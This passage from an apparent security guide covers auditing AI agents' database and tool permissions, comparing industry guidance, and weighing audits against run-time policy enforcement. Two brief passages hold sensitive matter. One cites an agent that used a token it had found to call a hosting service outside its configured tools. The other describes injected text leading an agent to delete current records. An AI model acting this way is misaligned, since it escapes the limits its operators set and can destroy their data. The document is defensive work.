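| Reversibility | Nobody has tested a restore of the payments table, and nobody can undo a disclosure |
| Exposure | Customers' messages reach the model |
| Remaining safeguards | None outside the model; the system prompt names the three permitted tables, but the database never receives it |
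| Rating | Critical |
| Fix | A new role with three reads and no right to call the stored function; three fixed queries in place of free SQL; a customer number that the server takes from the login session, not from the model |
| Responsible | Database administrator for the role, developer for the queries |

Because the rating is critical, the owner turns the tool off on the day of the report, and support staff look up refunds by hand. The administrator and the developer finish their changes on day 3.

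On day 4, the auditor repeats the tests. The tool no longer accepts SQL, so all 40 out-of-scope calls fail. A request for the second test customer's order also fails, and the three intended lookups work. The auditor then logs in to the copy directly under the new role. The reads and updates outside the register fail, but the deletion still succeeds because every role can call the function through `PUBLIC`. The administrator had revoked only the new role's own right to call it.

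The auditor reopens the finding. The administrator revokes the right from `PUBLIC` and grants it back to the accounting program, which needs it. On day 6, the deletion fails under the new role, and the accounting program still works. The new role has no update permissions, so it also can't make the 10 updates that the auditor never tried. The auditor closes the finding, and the owner turns the tool back on.

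The retest also leads to a new finding that only the server's code limits access to one customer's records, so anyone who copied the new role's password could read every customer's orders and payments. This rates high because there is no other protection and a disclosure can't be undone. The owner has to decide whether to pay for a separate database identity for each customer or sign a reason for accepting the risk. The old role also still has its 52 pairs. The refund server no longer holds that role's password, but other programs do, so the old role needs its own entry in the programme.

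### What current guidance asks for

Several organisations publish guidance that covers agents' access. None of it is law, and only some of it requires an auditor to compare what an agent can reach with what somebody intended it to reach.

The Cloud Security Alliance comes closest to requiring the comparison. Under its control on agent boundaries, the auditor must verify that the company has defined, documented and approved each agent's role, permitted actions and the interfaces it can call, and that technical barriers stop the agent from exceeding these limits. A separate control on sandboxing calls for evidence of boundary tests. But an auditor could satisfy much of this by reading other people's test reports, which may cover a different deployment from the one being audited.

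OWASP's *MCP02:2025* recommends documenting an agent's intended actions before deployment and translating them into specific scopes. The company should then review permissions periodically, and whenever they change, to find any that have grown. This review compares intended access with granted access. In the shop, it would find the 12 updates but could miss the stored function. The entry is part of a list of ten MCP risks that OWASP calls a beta release, so its wording may change.

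AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends a tool that flags permissions for resources outside the intended scope. It also recommends comparing permissions with logs of their use, reviewing the tool's findings weekly, and having people formally review permissions as often as each agent's risk requires. AWS sensibly asks these reviewers to decide whether the agent will still need a permission it hasn't used.

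AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* relies more on usage data and recommends generating policies from observed access. Like a role trimmed to match the logs, such a policy could leave out the refund rules. It can also permit access that the agent has used but shouldn't have. If the model read the payroll table by mistake last month, for example, the policy could allow it to do so again. The owner should therefore check the generated policy against the register before anyone applies it.

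The OWASP AI Exchange's tests for agents' tools mainly check that the designed controls work, including under attack. Its test for retrieval, in which an assistant searches a prepared index of a company's documents, compares access more directly. The tester queries the index under different users' credentials and checks that each user gets only what the original system would allow. If the index returns a forbidden passage, the test fails even if the model does not use it. The tester also checks that deleting or restricting a document in the original system does the same in the index. Scope audits should include this test, because an index can keep a copy of a file long after its owner has restricted the original.

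OWASP's list for agentic applications has entries on tool misuse and on the abuse of identities and privileges. Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads the list, summarises it in *Agentic Security* and recommends least privilege through strict tool scopes, credentials tied to one workflow, and approval of individual actions. He also warns that an agent can do harm with valid tools and the right permissions. In his example, an agent that is allowed to clear out old records receives text that leads it to treat current records as old. A scope audit would find nothing wrong if the owner meant the agent to delete records.

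The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not yet published comparable text for agents. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes a project to adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Overlays for single agents and for groups of agents are still proposals, and the only available draft is a January 2026 outline for predictive AI.

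| Guidance | Comparison of intended and real access |
|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Requires approved limits and evidence that they hold |
| OWASP, MCP list | Recommends comparing intended actions with granted scopes |
| AWS | Recommends it, mostly through permissions and usage logs |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Asks for it in retrieval; for tools, asks for tests of the designed controls |
| OWASP's agentic list, as Sotiropoulos summarises it | Recommends least privilege |
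| NIST | No agent overlay yet |

A company that wants one document to follow should probably start with the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines and add the direct tests from the OWASP AI Exchange.

### Periodic audits and run-time enforcement

Some security specialists would spend the money on checking every call as it happens instead of on an audit. An audit describes access on the day of the test, whereas an agent's requests depend on what it has just read. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue that a system should decide whether to authorise each tool call when the agent makes it, instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. The decision should also depend on whether the content that prompted the action was authorised to trigger it.

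Timing supports their argument. Help Net Security reports that the guidance from AWS and SANS specialists proposes measuring "attack surface minutes", the time a weakness stays exploitable before a control contains it. If a permission grows at a random point between two audits six months apart and no other control catches it, the excess lasts three months on average, or about 130,000 minutes. A policy engine that refuses every call without a matching rule can block use of the excess permission from the first minute. It also works while the model is misbehaving and needs no history, whereas the specialists would collect at least 30 days of normal activity before tuning a system that looks for unusual behaviour.

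Run-time enforcement may also become easier to install. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines points at which agent platforms let other software apply safety policies, so a company can use the same policy with different products. The OWASP GenAI Security Project announced in September 2026 that it had received the standard as a donation.

However, a policy engine enforces whatever policy it is given. If the shop's developer wrote the rules by copying the old database role's permissions and allowing every function the role could call, the engine would approve all 53 pairs. Somebody still has to decide that the job needs three reads, which is the purpose of the register.

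A check on every call may also test the wrong thing. In *Preventing Identity and Privilege Abuse in AI Agents*, Velida describes a personal project in which an assistant answers questions about health data. A gateway authenticates each of the assistant's requests for that data but, as Velida acknowledges, doesn't check whether the request fits the user's question. The assistant also has its own identity for the database that stores its conversations, with a role that isn't limited to particular operations such as reading or deleting. No tool offers deletion, so the credential allows more than the tools do, and an audit would record the difference.

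Enforcement can also have gaps. A policy engine in front of the configured tools wouldn't have stopped PocketOS's agent, which called the hosting company directly with a token it had found. Even when every call passes through the engine, a series of permitted calls can add up to something nobody would have permitted. An assistant allowed to look up one order at a time could look up 10,000. Surapani and colleagues include both run-time enforcement and limits on such totals among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

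Audits and enforcement therefore can't easily replace each other. Policies go out of date for the same reasons as audit results, since a new tool or a changed scope can make a rule too broad even if nobody edits it. AWS recommends automatic alerts whenever an agent's permissions change, which helps teams notice those changes sooner but won't reveal new code behind an unchanged permission.

With a limited budget, the shop should first remove access that the job never needs. A database role limited to three reads works without a policy engine, and nobody has to maintain rules about payroll. Run-time checks are worth adding where the right answer depends on the situation, such as which customer is asking, how large a refund is, or how many orders the assistant has already opened this hour. The auditor should test these checks like any other control and review the refused calls at each audit.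 A refusal may mean that someone tried to misuse the tool, or that the register left out something the job requires.

### Measuring progress

Several measures can help a manager judge whether the programme is working, but each can improve while the agents' access stays as dangerous as before.

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Share of integrations with a signed register entry | It leaves out integrations that nobody has found, and it counts entries that an owner signed without reading |
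| Share of excess pairs removed | It gives every pair the same weight, and it rises if the owner simply declares more access intended |
| Time from report to successful retest | An average over closed findings leaves out the ones that nobody has fixed |
| Share of fixes that pass their first retest | A careless retest raises it |
| Attack surface minutes | The total looks much smaller if the clock starts at discovery instead of when the access first became reachable |

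The first measure can fall because the programme is improving. Suppose the shop has signed entries for 18 of its 20 known integrations, or 90%. The security team then searches developers' laptops and finds 10 more. The share drops to 60%, although the shop now knows more about its agents. The manager should see the number of newly discovered integrations beside the percentage.

The percentage of excess access removed needs similar care. On day 4, the refund tool's new role had lost 49 of the 50 excess pairs (98%), but the remaining pair let it delete payment records. A count of open findings by rating would have included one critical finding. The programme can also report removed access separately from access that an owner later approved.

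The refund finding took six days from report to successful retest. If the shop closes nine findings in six days each and leaves a tenth, critical finding open for a year, the average for closed findings is still six days. The age of the oldest open critical finding would show the delay.

AWS also offers a five-level scale for how well a company manages agents' identities and permissions. At the lowest level, agents share long-lived keys and nobody reviews their access. At the highest, the company continuously checks permissions against baselines taken from usage logs, and people sign off on regular reviews. The scale is useful for planning, but a company could reach the top level without any owner having recorded what its agents were supposed to do, because the baselines can be drawn from their past behaviour.
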